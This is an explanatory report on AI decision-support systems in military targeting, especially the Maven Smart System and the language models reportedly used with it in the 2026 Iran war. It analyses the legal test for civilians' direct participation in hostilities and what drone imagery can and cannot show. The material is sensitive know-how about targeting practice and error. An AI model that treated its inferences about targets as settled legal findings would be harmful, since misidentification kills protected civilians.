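# AI in military targeting: reliability, error, and whether drone surveillance can show that a person is taking part in hostilities

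## Who may be attacked in war, and how drones and AI enter the decision

In military targeting, armed forces choose people and objects to attack, decide how to attack them and check the result. Since the late 2010s, several armed forces have added artificial intelligence (AI) to this process. The software sorts drone video, satellite images and intercepted communications, marks what it detects and, in some systems, proposes people or places to strike. The examples in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) include Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which classify people or objects, and ASGARD, a British prototype that, according to its makers, cuts the time from detection to strike from hours or days to minutes. Public sources give the most detail on the American Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the war with Iran that began on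 28 February 2026.

International humanitarian law, the rules that apply in armed conflict, limits whom armed forces may attack. If soldiers act on a label that wrongly marks a person as a target, they may kill someone the law protects.

### Distinction and the duty to verify

The central rule is distinction, which allows the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. Its main treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which governs wars between states and entered into force in 1978. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol, but distinction binds both as customary law, which arises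 from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

Members of a state's armed forces are combatants, apart from medical and religious personnel. The enemy may attack combatants at any time unless they have surrendered, been captured, or been put out of action by wounds or sickness. Nearly everyone else is a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which lawyers judge by a three-part test. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to presume that they are.

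Deciding who may be attacked is harder in wars against armed groups, because group members seldom wear uniforms and often live among civilians. Governments agree that an attacker may target a group's fighters but disagree about who belongs to the group. The Red Cross interprets the law to mean that only people with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting fighting role, may be attacked even when they are not fighting. It considers a group's cook or fundraiser a civilian. The United States defines membership more broadly. Intelligence that a man "belongs to" a group may therefore justify an attack under the US interpretation but not under the Red Cross's.

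Article 57 of the Protocol applies the principle of distinction by requiring the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. They keep both duties whatever software they use.

Human Rights Watch takes the meaning of "feasible" from a later weapons treaty, which defines it as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Algeria, in a declaration kept on record by WIPO, a United Nations agency, tied the word to the information and means available at the time. Under either wording, a mistaken attack is not automatically a breach, because the test is what the attacker knew and could have checked. An army with a drone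 overhead can check more than one without, but it may also have left itself less time to do so. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a fast, AI-supported way of fighting cannot then use the resulting lack of time as an excuse. The treaty wording does not settle this point, which matters a good deal for systems promoted for their speed.

### From sensor to strike

US military doctrine divides the path to a strike into six steps:

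- find: a sensor or an analyst picks out something that may be a target;
- fix: staff establish what it is and exactly where;
- track: they keep it under observation;
- target: they decide whether an attack would be lawful and worthwhile, choose a weapon and obtain approval;
- engage: the weapon is released;
- assess: they examine the result and decide whether to strike again.

The legal decision is made mainly in the fourth step, but it depends on the first three. If analysts pick out the wrong man at the start, careful tracking only gives them his precise location.

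For a planned target, staff may spend days or weeks on a file, with lawyers and weapons specialists reviewing it before anyone schedules the strike. The file can still go out of date before the strike. When a target appears during an operation, such as a vehicle leaving a compound under watch, staff may have only minutes to go through all six steps. They are working from live information, but may have no time to seek a second source.

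Each type of sensor provides different information. Full-motion video, the continuous daylight or infrared picture from a drone, shows movement live, such as who enters a house, how a group spreads out, or where a vehicle turns. It covers a small area, and a person seen from high up may fill only a few pixels. Intercepted signals can reveal what people say and whom they contact. They can also locate a phone, although its owner may be elsewhere. Satellites cover far more ground and show buildings, vehicles and fortifications, but most photograph a given place only at intervals, so an image that was accurate when taken can mislead a year later. Analysts combine the three. For example, a signal may place a phone in a house, video may show who leaves the house, and a satellite image may show what stands next door.

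### Decision support and autonomous weapons

AI can enter the targeting process in two ways. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI decision support system proposes targets or actions to a human who decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is being carried out, and they need not contain AI; some people count landmines among them. Decision support systems can be used in most of the targeting process to filter and flag information, forecast enemy movements or recommend a course of action. They can also nominate a person as a target because his pattern of life, the record of his movements and contacts over time, resembles that of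 people already under suspicion.

An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it. The same error by a decision support system causes harm only if a human accepts the output and acts on it, so preventing harm depends heavily on whether users can challenge that output.

The border between decision support systems and autonomous weapons is not fixed. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air defence system, which has a manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages without the operator. They also warn that people can start passively approving whatever a decision support system recommends. A human then still formally makes the decision, but in practice the system differs little from an autonomous weapon.

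### Two kinds of error

A system that flags possible targets can err by flagging someone who is not a lawful target (a false positive) or by failing to flag someone who is (a false negative).

| | The person is a lawful target | The person is not a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags the person | Correct flag (true positive) | False positive: an attack would hit someone whom the law protects |
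| The system does not flag the person | False negative: a fighter goes unnoticed and may attack | Correctly left alone (true negative) |

A targeting system can mistake civilians for fighters or miss fighters, and developers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If they raise the threshold for flagging a person, the system will endanger fewer civilians but miss more fighters. Engineers may make this choice about who bears the risk long before a commander sees the system.

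Whether an error is called a false positive or a false negative depends on what the system looks for. When software searches for civilians near a target, the dangerous error is a false negative, which means failing to detect civilians who are there. Readers of a test report therefore first need to know what the testers counted as a positive.

A detector can correctly label someone as a "person", but that label gives no legal grounds to attack them. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, described an early example in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Human screeners of drone video had learned to tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. The algorithms could not, partly because the difference might be only three pixels. The aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft, one of the contractors, settled for two classes, people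 and vehicles. Manson says the algorithms have improved since.

### The Maven Smart System

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017. According to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), it began as a narrow experiment to help analysts cope with drone footage. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. The data company Palantir took its place and built the Maven Smart System. "Maven" refers to the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images; the Smart System is the platform on which users see and act on the results.

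According to CSIS, the platform gathers data from many feeds, including 179 in 2024 at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a detected target, compare available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the effect. One program thus covers every step from find to assess. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

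CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS also says the platform can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this.

The role of commercial language models, programs that answer questions and draft text, is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, was added to the platform in late 2024 and that commanders can use the combination to generate lists of targets ranked by strategic importance. Military Times adds that it drafts a legal justification for each strike. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, the BBC's sources said that Claude and other models received satellite and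 drone data, helped identify potential targets and helped with one-page reports for superiors. CSIS is more cautious, referring to questions in ordinary language and patterns across thousands of detections. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*) that the platform can search intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran.

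According to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Stanley disclosed in a court filing that US forces had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to help strike 2,000 targets in the first four days. The wording quoted in Dawn's *Musk’s Grok used to plot strikes against Iran, US govt reveals* links Grok to the strikes less directly, crediting the Maven platform with enabling them and Grok with adding efficiency. The filing also supported a government motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres, which gave officials a reason to stress the model's value. CSIS names only Claude as the model behind the platform up to that point. The public record does not show which account of those four days is right.

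The models have since changed again. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the plan to replace Anthropic's products, which followed a dispute over limits on their use. On 5 October the Pentagon said that it had stopped using them, although people familiar with the matter said that Claude had still been in use the week before (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline). These changes make reliability harder to judge because test results from one model may not hold for its replacement.

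CSIS reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. A missile also hit a school in Minab that day. The newest report, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, late October 2026), repeats the officials' figure of more than 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Stanley put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and Klare cites a White House count that matches.

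These figures count the targets struck in a campaign that used Maven. They don't distinguish the targets that the software found first, and Manson says the first day's thousand was not due to AI alone. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* said that all 13,000 strikes had "AI assistance", which could mean anything from spotting a launcher to comparing fuel loads. From the White House count, Klare lists command-and-control, air defence and industrial targets. None of the published totals separates out attacks on individual people, so the best-documented case of AI-supported targeting offers little evidence about the hardest judgement, whether a particular person may be attacked.

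Use of Maven continues to spread. Manson counted more than 25,000 accounts in March 2026. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users, but only by projecting forward Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in March made Maven a permanent budget programme. Terrill reports that every Marine Corps command has been able to obtain accounts since 1 October, and officials say that the system processes about six million pages of text a day.

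Commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images. Stanley says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that they now receive them within minutes, with the targets already detected. They still have a duty to do everything feasible to verify those targets. When is an AI-supported finding that a person may be attacked good enough to act on?

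## What has to be shown: the legal test of direct participation in hostilities

A reviewer can judge an AI-supported finding only against the facts the law requires. For a civilian, those facts concern direct participation in hostilities.

In wars between states, Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 13(3) of Additional Protocol II uses the same words for conflicts between a government and organised armed groups. Both developed from Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protects people who take no "active" part in hostilities. The French texts use one expression for both "active" and "direct", and lawyers generally treat the two words as synonyms.

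The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol II either. Krebsbach (2017) reports in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual does not accept the exact wording as customary law but supports the principle behind it.

No treaty defines direct participation. A 1987 Red Cross commentary sets only outer limits, rejecting a definition confined to combat as too narrow and one covering the whole war effort as too broad, because in modern war the whole population contributes to some extent. To fill the gap, the ICRC held five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts from armed forces, governments, universities and other organisations. It had hoped for a consensus text, but according to the law review article *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, November 2025), the experts could not agree. The ICRC therefore published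 its own view in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), written by its legal adviser, Melzer. The guidance does not bind states. Krebsbach, a US Marine Corps lawyer, rejects much of it but still calls it important and thorough.

### The three elements

The guidance ties the loss of protection to a specific act. A civilian's job, opinions or family connections do not count. The act must meet all three of these conditions:

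- threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm the military operations or military capacity of a party to the conflict, or else to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects from attack;
- direct causation: the harm is likely to follow directly from the act itself, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part;
- belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

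The harm need not occur, as long as it can reasonably be expected. Military harm has no minimum size and need not involve violence. Disrupting supplies, clearing the enemy's mines, tapping the high command's telephones and passing on the position of a target all qualify. A civilian's refusal to work for an army as an informant does not. An act with no military effect qualifies only if it is likely to cause death, injury or destruction. Sniping at civilians therefore qualifies, but cutting off a town's electricity or water does not.

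The requirement of direct causation excludes most of the ways civilians support a war. Melzer takes "direct" to mean that the act causes the harm in one step. People who finance an armed group, make its weapons or feed its fighters may be indispensable to it, but they only build up or maintain its capacity to do harm. An act also does not meet the requirement merely because an unbroken chain of events connects it to the harm.

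A strict one-step rule would exclude people who cause harm only by acting together. In a drone attack, for example, one person flies the aircraft, another illuminates the target, and others collect data, control the missile or pass on orders. Few of them would cause the harm alone, but all take a direct part because each contribution is integral to one concrete operation. Closeness in time or space is only an indication of direct causation. Someone who lays a mine causes harm directly even if it explodes much later, while someone who brings food to fighters in the middle of a battle contributes only indirectly.

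Belligerent nexus depends on the purpose shown by the design of the act, and usually not on the person's state of mind. Almost all the experts agreed that soldiers cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation. As a result, even a child or a civilian acting under threat can lose protection from attack. State of mind matters only in rare cases, such as when a driver does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb.

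The same visible behaviour can fall on either side of this line. Refugees who block a road may badly delay an army, but the nexus is absent because delaying it is not the purpose of their flight. If civilians block the same road to help insurgents withdraw, the nexus exists. It is generally absent when people defend themselves against unlawful violence, keep order, riot against the authorities or fight other civilians for reasons unrelated to the war. Ordinary crime also lacks it, including the theft of military equipment for private use. The attacker must decide, from facts that others could verify, whether the conduct can reasonably be perceived in its circumstances as designed to help one side by harming the other.

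### When participation begins and ends

The words "for such time" make timing part of the test. Participation covers the hostile act, preparations that are an integral part of it, and travel to and from the place where it is carried out.

Preparing for a specific attack counts as direct participation, but building a general ability to carry out future attacks does not. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack in the combat area is direct participation, even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew has yet to choose a target. Moving the same bombs to a storehouse for unspecified later use is not.

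The journey out begins when the person physically sets off to carry out the operation. The return ends when he has physically separated himself from the operation, for example by hiding his weapon and taking up other activities. Some of the experts feared that counting the return would lead to unnecessary attacks on people who had finished fighting. Where no journey is needed, as with an attack on a computer network, only the act and the preparation integral to it count as direct participation.

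The guidance is least clear on people who make bombs. Melzer writes that assembling and storing an improvised bomb in a workshop does not cause harm directly, but that preparing weapons for a specific hostile act would almost certainly count as direct participation. A man who builds up a stock of bombs is therefore protected from attack, but he may lose that protection if he prepares one for use against a convoy the next day. The experts disagreed on whether bomb-making by armed groups could amount to preparation for a concrete operation.

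### Six cases

The table applies the Red Cross's reading to six civilians who have no lasting fighting role in an armed group.

| Case | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Direct participation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man lays a bomb for one side on a road that enemy troops use | Met | Met | Met | Yes, from setting out until he has returned |
| A lookout reports troop positions to the attacking side | Met | Met, as part of the attack | Met | Yes, while he does so |
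| A driver takes ammunition to an active firing position | Met | Met, as part of the fighting | Met, if he knows what he is doing | Almost certainly |
| A driver takes ammunition to a distant depot | Harm may follow later | Not met | Does not decide the case | No |
| A cook feeds fighters | Harm may follow later | Not met | Does not decide the case | No |
| A farmer carries a rifle to defend himself against unlawful violence | Met only if he is likely to use it | Depends on its use | Not met | No |

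The bomb-layer is the least controversial case. But if he is a criminal acting on a private grudge, the nexus to the conflict is missing, even if he plants the same bomb on the same road.

Whether a lookout takes a direct part in hostilities depends on what the information is for. The experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover and indicated their position to the attacking force. They considered her a direct participant because the attack depended on the information she passed on. One of several lookouts in an ambush takes a direct part even if the others could have managed without him. A civilian who gathers intelligence of no tactical use does not take a direct part on this reading.

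The two drivers may have the same truck and cargo, and differ only in their destination and its link to the fighting. The Israeli Supreme Court has also treated driving ammunition to the place of its use as direct participation, although Hathaway and colleagues list transport to the front among the contested activities. A truck taking ammunition to a distant depot is a lawful target, but its driver is not. An attacker must therefore count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when judging whether destroying the truck would be proportionate.

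The cook's work may be essential to the fighters and done beside them, but it does not itself harm the enemy. An attack on the fighters around him can still lawfully kill him if the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

The farmer is the hardest to judge from outside. According to the 1987 commentary, hostilities can include the time during which a civilian is carrying a weapon, so his rifle is relevant, but it does not show why he is carrying it. If he uses necessary and proportionate force against soldiers who are looting or trying to murder his family, he keeps his protection from attack. If such self-defence removed that protection, an unlawful attack would become lawful as soon as its victim resisted. This exception does not cover a farmer who fires on troops to help the other side.

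### The second route: a continuous combat function

Under the Red Cross's reading, a person with a continuous combat function in an armed group that is a party to the conflict is no longer a civilian, and may therefore be attacked even between fights. Melzer gives two reasons. If every member of an armed group were a civilian, one side's army would consist entirely of civilians. Its members would also have an advantage over government soldiers, who may be attacked at any time. That advantage would give members of the group an incentive to farm by day and fight by night.

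The function must involve preparing, carrying out or commanding acts that would count as direct participation. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can have this function before his first attack. People who recruit or train others, raise money, spread propaganda, or smuggle or make weapons outside specific operations do not have it, however long they have worked for the group. A man who completed basic training and then went home resembles a reservist, and he is a civilian unless the group calls him back.

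Armed groups seldom keep membership lists that an enemy can consult. A uniform, a distinctive sign or certain weapons may reveal a fighting role. Repeated participation in attacks may also reveal one, if the circumstances suggest a lasting role rather than help with a particular operation. Family ties, clan and general affiliation are not enough. The role ends when the person gives it up. He can do this without announcing it, for example by moving away from the group for good and returning to civilian life, or by changing permanently to political work.

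### An act and a role need different evidence

A finding about an act has to show what the person is doing, what harm is likely to follow, how directly it would follow and which side the act is meant to support. The finding covers a short period and has to be current, because the authority to attack ends with the act.

A finding that someone is a member of an armed group concerns his role over time. The evidence has to show that the group is a party to the conflict, that his work for it includes fighting, planning or commanding, and that he still does this work. Such a finding can justify attacking him even while he is asleep. If the finding is wrong, a civilian is in danger at all times until someone corrects it.

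The experts described the same difference in military practice. Troops who respond to an attack often know little about the people in front of them and have to judge them by what they do, so the troops can generally use force only while the hostile act lasts. Forces that plan an operation in advance, with solid intelligence about a person's function in a group, may strike that person even when he or she is not fighting.

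Evidence that a person committed a hostile act cannot simply replace evidence that he has a lasting role in an armed group, or the reverse. A video of a man planting a bomb may establish the act beyond dispute but leave his role open, since he may have done it only once or under pressure. Intelligence that links his phone to a commander may suggest some connection with the group, but it does not show that he is attacking anyone today, or that he fights for the group at all. The difference matters in signature strikes, in which attackers select people by their behaviour without knowing who they are. The rule that people are presumed protected in case of doubt applies to both findings.

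### Wider readings of the law

Hathaway and colleagues place current views of direct participation on a range from a "narrow" reading, which they identify mainly with the Red Cross, to a "broad" one, for which the US Manual is their main example. Both readings cover people who plant bombs, operate weapons or direct artillery fire. They differ on much of the work that supports an attack, and on how long a person may be targeted. Hathaway and colleagues want states to give up the broad reading. Some of their examples show how far it could be stretched, and states may not have taken it that far.

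**Causation and time.** Michael Schmitt is a law professor who wrote a paper for the Red Cross's expert meetings and later published a critique of the guidance. He is the main scholar Hathaway and colleagues cite for a longer period of participation, one that extends as far before and after the attack as the causal link does. The argument is strongest for roadside bombs, because planting one may take minutes, while the planning, reconnaissance and purchase of materials may take weeks. An army allowed to act only during the planting will often be too late.

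The drawback is that these earlier stages usually involve many more people than the attack itself. The chain of causes also has no obvious end, since it could extend to whoever sold the wire or whoever lent the car.

The choice between the narrow and broad readings can affect many people in Ukraine, where civilians can use a phone app called ePPO to report an incoming missile or drone to the air defences within seconds. Under both readings, making such a report is direct participation. Under the narrow reading, participation lasts from opening the app until the transmission is complete. Hathaway and colleagues warn that a broad reading might cover the whole time the app is ready for use. The app is part of a government platform that is on about 19 million phones.

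Under the US Manual, direct participation includes acts that make an effective and substantial contribution to an enemy's ability to conduct or "sustain" combat operations, but not work in a munitions factory far from the fighting. A person can also become a target by belonging to an armed group that is fighting a state, even without having formally joined it. Signs of membership include following the group's orders, using its safe houses, and travelling with its members in remote places.

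Krebsbach, writing in a personal capacity, defends a similar approach. The "totality of the circumstances" test he proposes is whether a person, formally or continuously, does work for the group that a member of a state's armed forces would ordinarily do. His best argument is about equal treatment. An enlisted army cook can lawfully be attacked at any time, even while asleep, but on the Red Cross's reading a cook for an armed group is a civilian. Krebsbach objects that this lets the group's support staff use the law to protect themselves from attack, and so rewards a force for hiding among civilians.

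The American judge Stephen Williams reached a similar view in 2010 in the case of Al-Bihani, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay who had cooked for an armed group in Afghanistan and carried a weapon that it gave him. Williams thought it senseless that the president could use force against the fighters but not against the armed people who enabled them to fight. The case was about detention, and Al-Bihani was armed, so it is weaker authority for attacking an unarmed cook.

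Whether the Red Cross's reading favours armed groups depends on whether one compares a group's cook to a soldier who cooks for an army or to a civilian contractor who does. Melzer compares a group's support staff to the private contractors and civilian employees who accompany state forces but remain civilians. The enemy may not target a contractor for cooking for an army.

Membership is also harder to establish for a group than for an army. An army enrols even its cooks and puts them in uniform, while the US approach has to infer that someone belongs to a group from their conduct and the company they keep. The Manual supports several of its signs of membership with rulings on detainees, but a strike is irreversible, whereas a court can still release someone whose detention it wrongly approved.

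On the Red Cross's reading, a civilian who fights repeatedly but has no continuous combat function regains protection after each hostile act and loses it again with the next. Critics call this a "revolving door" and object that soldiers have to wait for an opponent to reappear before they may shoot. Melzer accepts the description but considers the result part of the law's design. He argues that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next, and that attacks based on such predictions would kill people who pose no threat at the time.

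Under the US Manual, a person whom the attacker assesses to be engaged in a pattern of direct participation does not regain protection between acts, but only when he stops permanently. This answers the military objection, but it makes it hard for the person to prove that he has stopped. A village lookout who wants to stop may have no safe way to tell the enemy, and the armed group may punish him if he publicly renounces it. The attacker must also decide that a pattern exists before knowing whether the person will act again.

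The Israeli Supreme Court took a middle position in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It treated members of the Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but it read "direct part" widely enough to include those who plan an attack or send others to carry it out. General support, such as giving money, does not count. The court held that someone who takes part sporadically regains protection once he detaches himself, but someone who has made an armed organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts remains unprotected during the short rests between them, because each rest is preparation for the next act. Hathaway and colleagues consider it unsettled how much participation counts as "repeated".

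### One bomb-layer under three readings

Suppose a man has laid two bombs on a military road for an armed group, three weeks apart, and farmed in between. After the second bomb, a drone follows him home, and for several days he does nothing but work in his fields. May the army attack him?

| Reading | While he plans a particular attack | On the way, at the road and on the return | At home between attacks |
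|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross guidance | Only if the preparation is already an integral part of that attack | Yes | No, unless he has a continuous combat function |
| Israeli judgment of 2006 | Yes, planning is direct participation | Yes | Only if he has a role in the organisation and the attacks form a chain with short rests |
| US Manual | Yes, planning is direct participation | Yes | Yes, if he belongs to the group, or if the army assesses that he is engaged in a pattern and he has not permanently stopped |

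All three readings allow an attack while he is at the road. They differ once he is back in his fields, although the drone's pictures are the same. Under the Red Cross's reading, the army needs evidence of a lasting fighting role, and two bombs may support that finding without proving it. Under the Israeli judgment, it also matters whether three weeks is a short rest. The US Manual requires the least additional evidence for an attack, since membership of the group would be enough and two acts might count as a pattern.

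A target file that calls the man a "known bomb-layer" therefore leaves out his role in the group, how his attacks relate to one another, and whether he has stopped. A reviewer needs these facts under every reading of the law.

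## What drone surveillance can show about each part of the test

The drone that followed the bomb-layer home could record where he went and, with a good enough camera, what he did with his hands, but not what work he did for the armed group or whether he planned to lay a third bomb. Analysts have to infer the likely harm, the causal link and the purpose from the acts and movements they see on video, usually with help from another source.

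### How much detail a picture contains

The ground resolution of a digital image is the width of ground that each pixel covers. An analyst cannot make out the shape of an object that fills only one or two pixels.

In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army researcher, compared what observers could make out in models of vehicles and soldiers with the finest black and white stripes they could distinguish under the same conditions. Engineers still use his results, the Johnson criteria, as a rule of thumb. An observer has an even chance of detecting an object if the image is sharp enough to distinguish about one pair of stripes across the object's narrow side. Recognising its general kind takes four pairs, and identifying its type takes a little more than six. Each pair takes up at least two pixels, so the three tasks need roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels. "Identifying" here means telling one model of tank from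 another, not finding out who a person is.

Suppose a man is carrying either a rifle, 90 cm long and 5 cm thick, or a shovel, 140 cm long with a blade 25 cm wide. The table shows how many pixels each would cover if its full length faced the camera.

| | 20 cm per pixel | 10 cm per pixel | 2 cm per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's shoulders (50 cm) | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Rifle, length | 4.5 | 9 | 45 |
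| Rifle, thickness | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Shovel, length | 7 | 14 | 70 |
| Shovel, width of blade | 1.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

At 10 cm per pixel, the rifle is a faint line nine pixels long and the shovel is a somewhat longer one. An analyst could tell them apart by the shovel's blade, but it covers only two or three pixels, so the analyst could detect it without being able to recognise it. Recognising it would require a resolution of about 3 cm per pixel. Length is an unreliable guide because it changes with the viewing angle. A rifle held upright appears only 64 cm long from 45 degrees and almost disappears from directly above.

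The criteria describe still objects, and movement can make up for some missing detail. For example, a man who repeatedly drives a tool into the ground is probably not holding a rifle. But haze, vibration and video compression make objects harder to identify.

US defence and intelligence agencies also grade whole clips on the Video National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale. The grade reflects the most demanding task a trained analyst could do with the clip. For example, following a vehicle takes less detail than making out what someone is holding. A reviewer can ask for the grade of the clip used to support a finding and compare it with what the analyst claims to have seen. The tasks concern objects and movements, so even a high grade does not establish a person's purpose.

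### What the camera misses

Zooming in shows more detail but covers less ground. A frame 1,280 pixels wide covers 128 metres of ground at 10 cm per pixel. If the operator zooms in to 2 cm per pixel to see the shovel better, the frame covers only about 26 metres and no longer shows anyone standing outside it.

Drone operators can also miss things that are obvious from the ground. On 16 July 2014, Israeli forces used armed drones to watch a compound at Gaza's harbour where, according to their intelligence, Hamas fighters would gather. The operators saw figures run in and classified them as fighters. Two missiles killed four children aged 10 and 11 and injured four more, although the drone team had counted only three or four figures in all.

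Israel's Attorney General later accepted that an observer on the ground could easily see that the figures were children, as journalists' photographs showed. The state maintained that its forces could not have seen this from the air, and a military expert who reviewed the video found it very difficult to tell. That may excuse the operators, but the forces had relied on the video to confirm that no civilians were present. If viewers could not tell a ten-year-old from an adult in it, they could not use it to verify that the figures were fighters either.

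Infrared cameras detect differences in heat, so they work in the dark and may pick out a recently fired gun barrel or freshly turned soil, but they do not show colour. Shiri Krebs, a law professor at Deakin University in Australia, gives an example in *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, published by Articles of War. In October 2015, the crew of a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 patients and staff. The crew was relying on infrared, which could not show the red of the hospital's emblem.

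Some infrared cameras also do not show enough detail to identify someone. The German armed forces photographed protest camps from the air during the 2007 G8 summit, and the defence ministry later reported that the infrared camera could not identify people, according to the judgment VG Schwerin (2011). Newer cameras are sharper, but distance and viewing angle still limit them.

Coverage also has gaps. Trees and roofs hide people, cloud moves in, and aircraft run low on fuel. After each gap, analysts have to identify the person they were following again. If they mistake the man who leaves a house for the one who entered it, they attribute one man's acts to another. Drone video usually has no sound, so a quarrel between neighbours and a briefing before an attack may look the same.

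### When video can be enough

In *Lifting the fog of war*, a commentary for the Danish Institute for International Studies, Frederik Rosén argues that drones remove many of the usual reasons for not looking longer before an attack. They can arrive early, stay unnoticed and watch without putting a crew at risk. He concludes that a force that has drones must use them to take care in any attack, including one by ground troops, just as soldiers must use their binoculars before they fire shells. This is a good argument for a duty to look, but Rosén overstates what the cameras can show when he writes of conflicts marked by "total visibility".

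The legal test is easier to apply to drone footage because belligerent nexus rarely depends on private motives. Analysts do not need to know why a man fights for one side, as long as his conduct shows that he is doing so.

In one hypothetical case, a drone watches a man in daylight for two hours without a break. He carries a machine gun to a wall above a road, waits for an army patrol and opens fire. The video shows muzzle flashes as the patrol reports incoming fire. The harm and the direct causation are plain. Because he chose the position and waited for the patrol, self-defence and a private quarrel are implausible, so analysts can reasonably infer the nexus as well. If the camera stays on him as he runs off with the gun, it also shows that his participation has not yet ended.

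Laying a bomb takes longer and gives analysts more to see. A man might dig in the wheel track of a road that only the army uses, lower an object into the hole, run a wire to a ditch and cover both. The whole sequence is very unlikely to have an innocent explanation, even though each act could have one. Watching for longer also gives analysts a chance to notice evidence that he is not laying a bomb, such as a road crew arriving with more pipe.

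Even in these two cases, the finding depends on facts that the video doesn't show. The patrol has to confirm that it came under fire, and someone has to know who uses the road. Under the Red Cross's reading, the finding also no longer applies once the man has returned.

### Five harder scenes

A man digging beside a road at dusk may be laying a bomb or clearing a drain. A drone can show the digging, but the likely harm depends on what he puts in the hole, which his back may hide. The army often doesn't have to guess, because engineers can inspect the hole after he leaves and before the next convoy passes. A bomb-layer may escape in the meantime, which is a real military disadvantage, but that risk is not evidence that this man is laying a bomb.

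**Carrying a long object.** On 5 January 2009, Israeli forces fired on the Al-Samouni family's house near Gaza City because they believed a drone image showed five men with rocket-propelled grenades. The men were holding firewood. Krebs puts the number of civilians killed at 21. Israeli soldiers on the ground had the missing information, because they had told the extended family to gather in that house. Where many men own guns, even a correctly identified rifle is weak evidence of what its owner is about to do.

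**Gathering.** Video shows how many people have gathered, but often little about why. In 2011, US officers in Ankara could not tell whether a group of men in heavy jackets were civilians or guerrillas, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blog emptywheel. The officers became suspicious because guerrillas often used the area, and they alerted their Turkish counterparts. Turkish warplanes then killed 34 men in what the report describes as an attack on Kurdish civilians.

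**Driving in convoy.** Vehicles travelling close together may be carrying fighters to an attack, guests to a wedding or traders who are afraid of robbers. The camera records the route and may show people loading cargo. As with the two ammunition drivers in the Red Cross's guidance, whether the people in the vehicles are taking part in hostilities depends on where they are going and what will happen there. Video alone can't show this until they arrive, but an intercepted call or an informant at the destination may reveal it sooner.

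**Leaving a firing site.** Suppose rockets are launched from an orchard, and a drone some distance away turns its camera towards it. Forty seconds later, the operator sees two men running and a third driving away. They may be the launch crew returning from the attack, in which case they are still lawful targets, or farm workers fleeing because they expect the army to fire back. Radar can establish where and when the rockets were launched, but not who fired them. A sharper picture of the three men would not help much, because the drone did not record what they did in the forty seconds before the operator found them.

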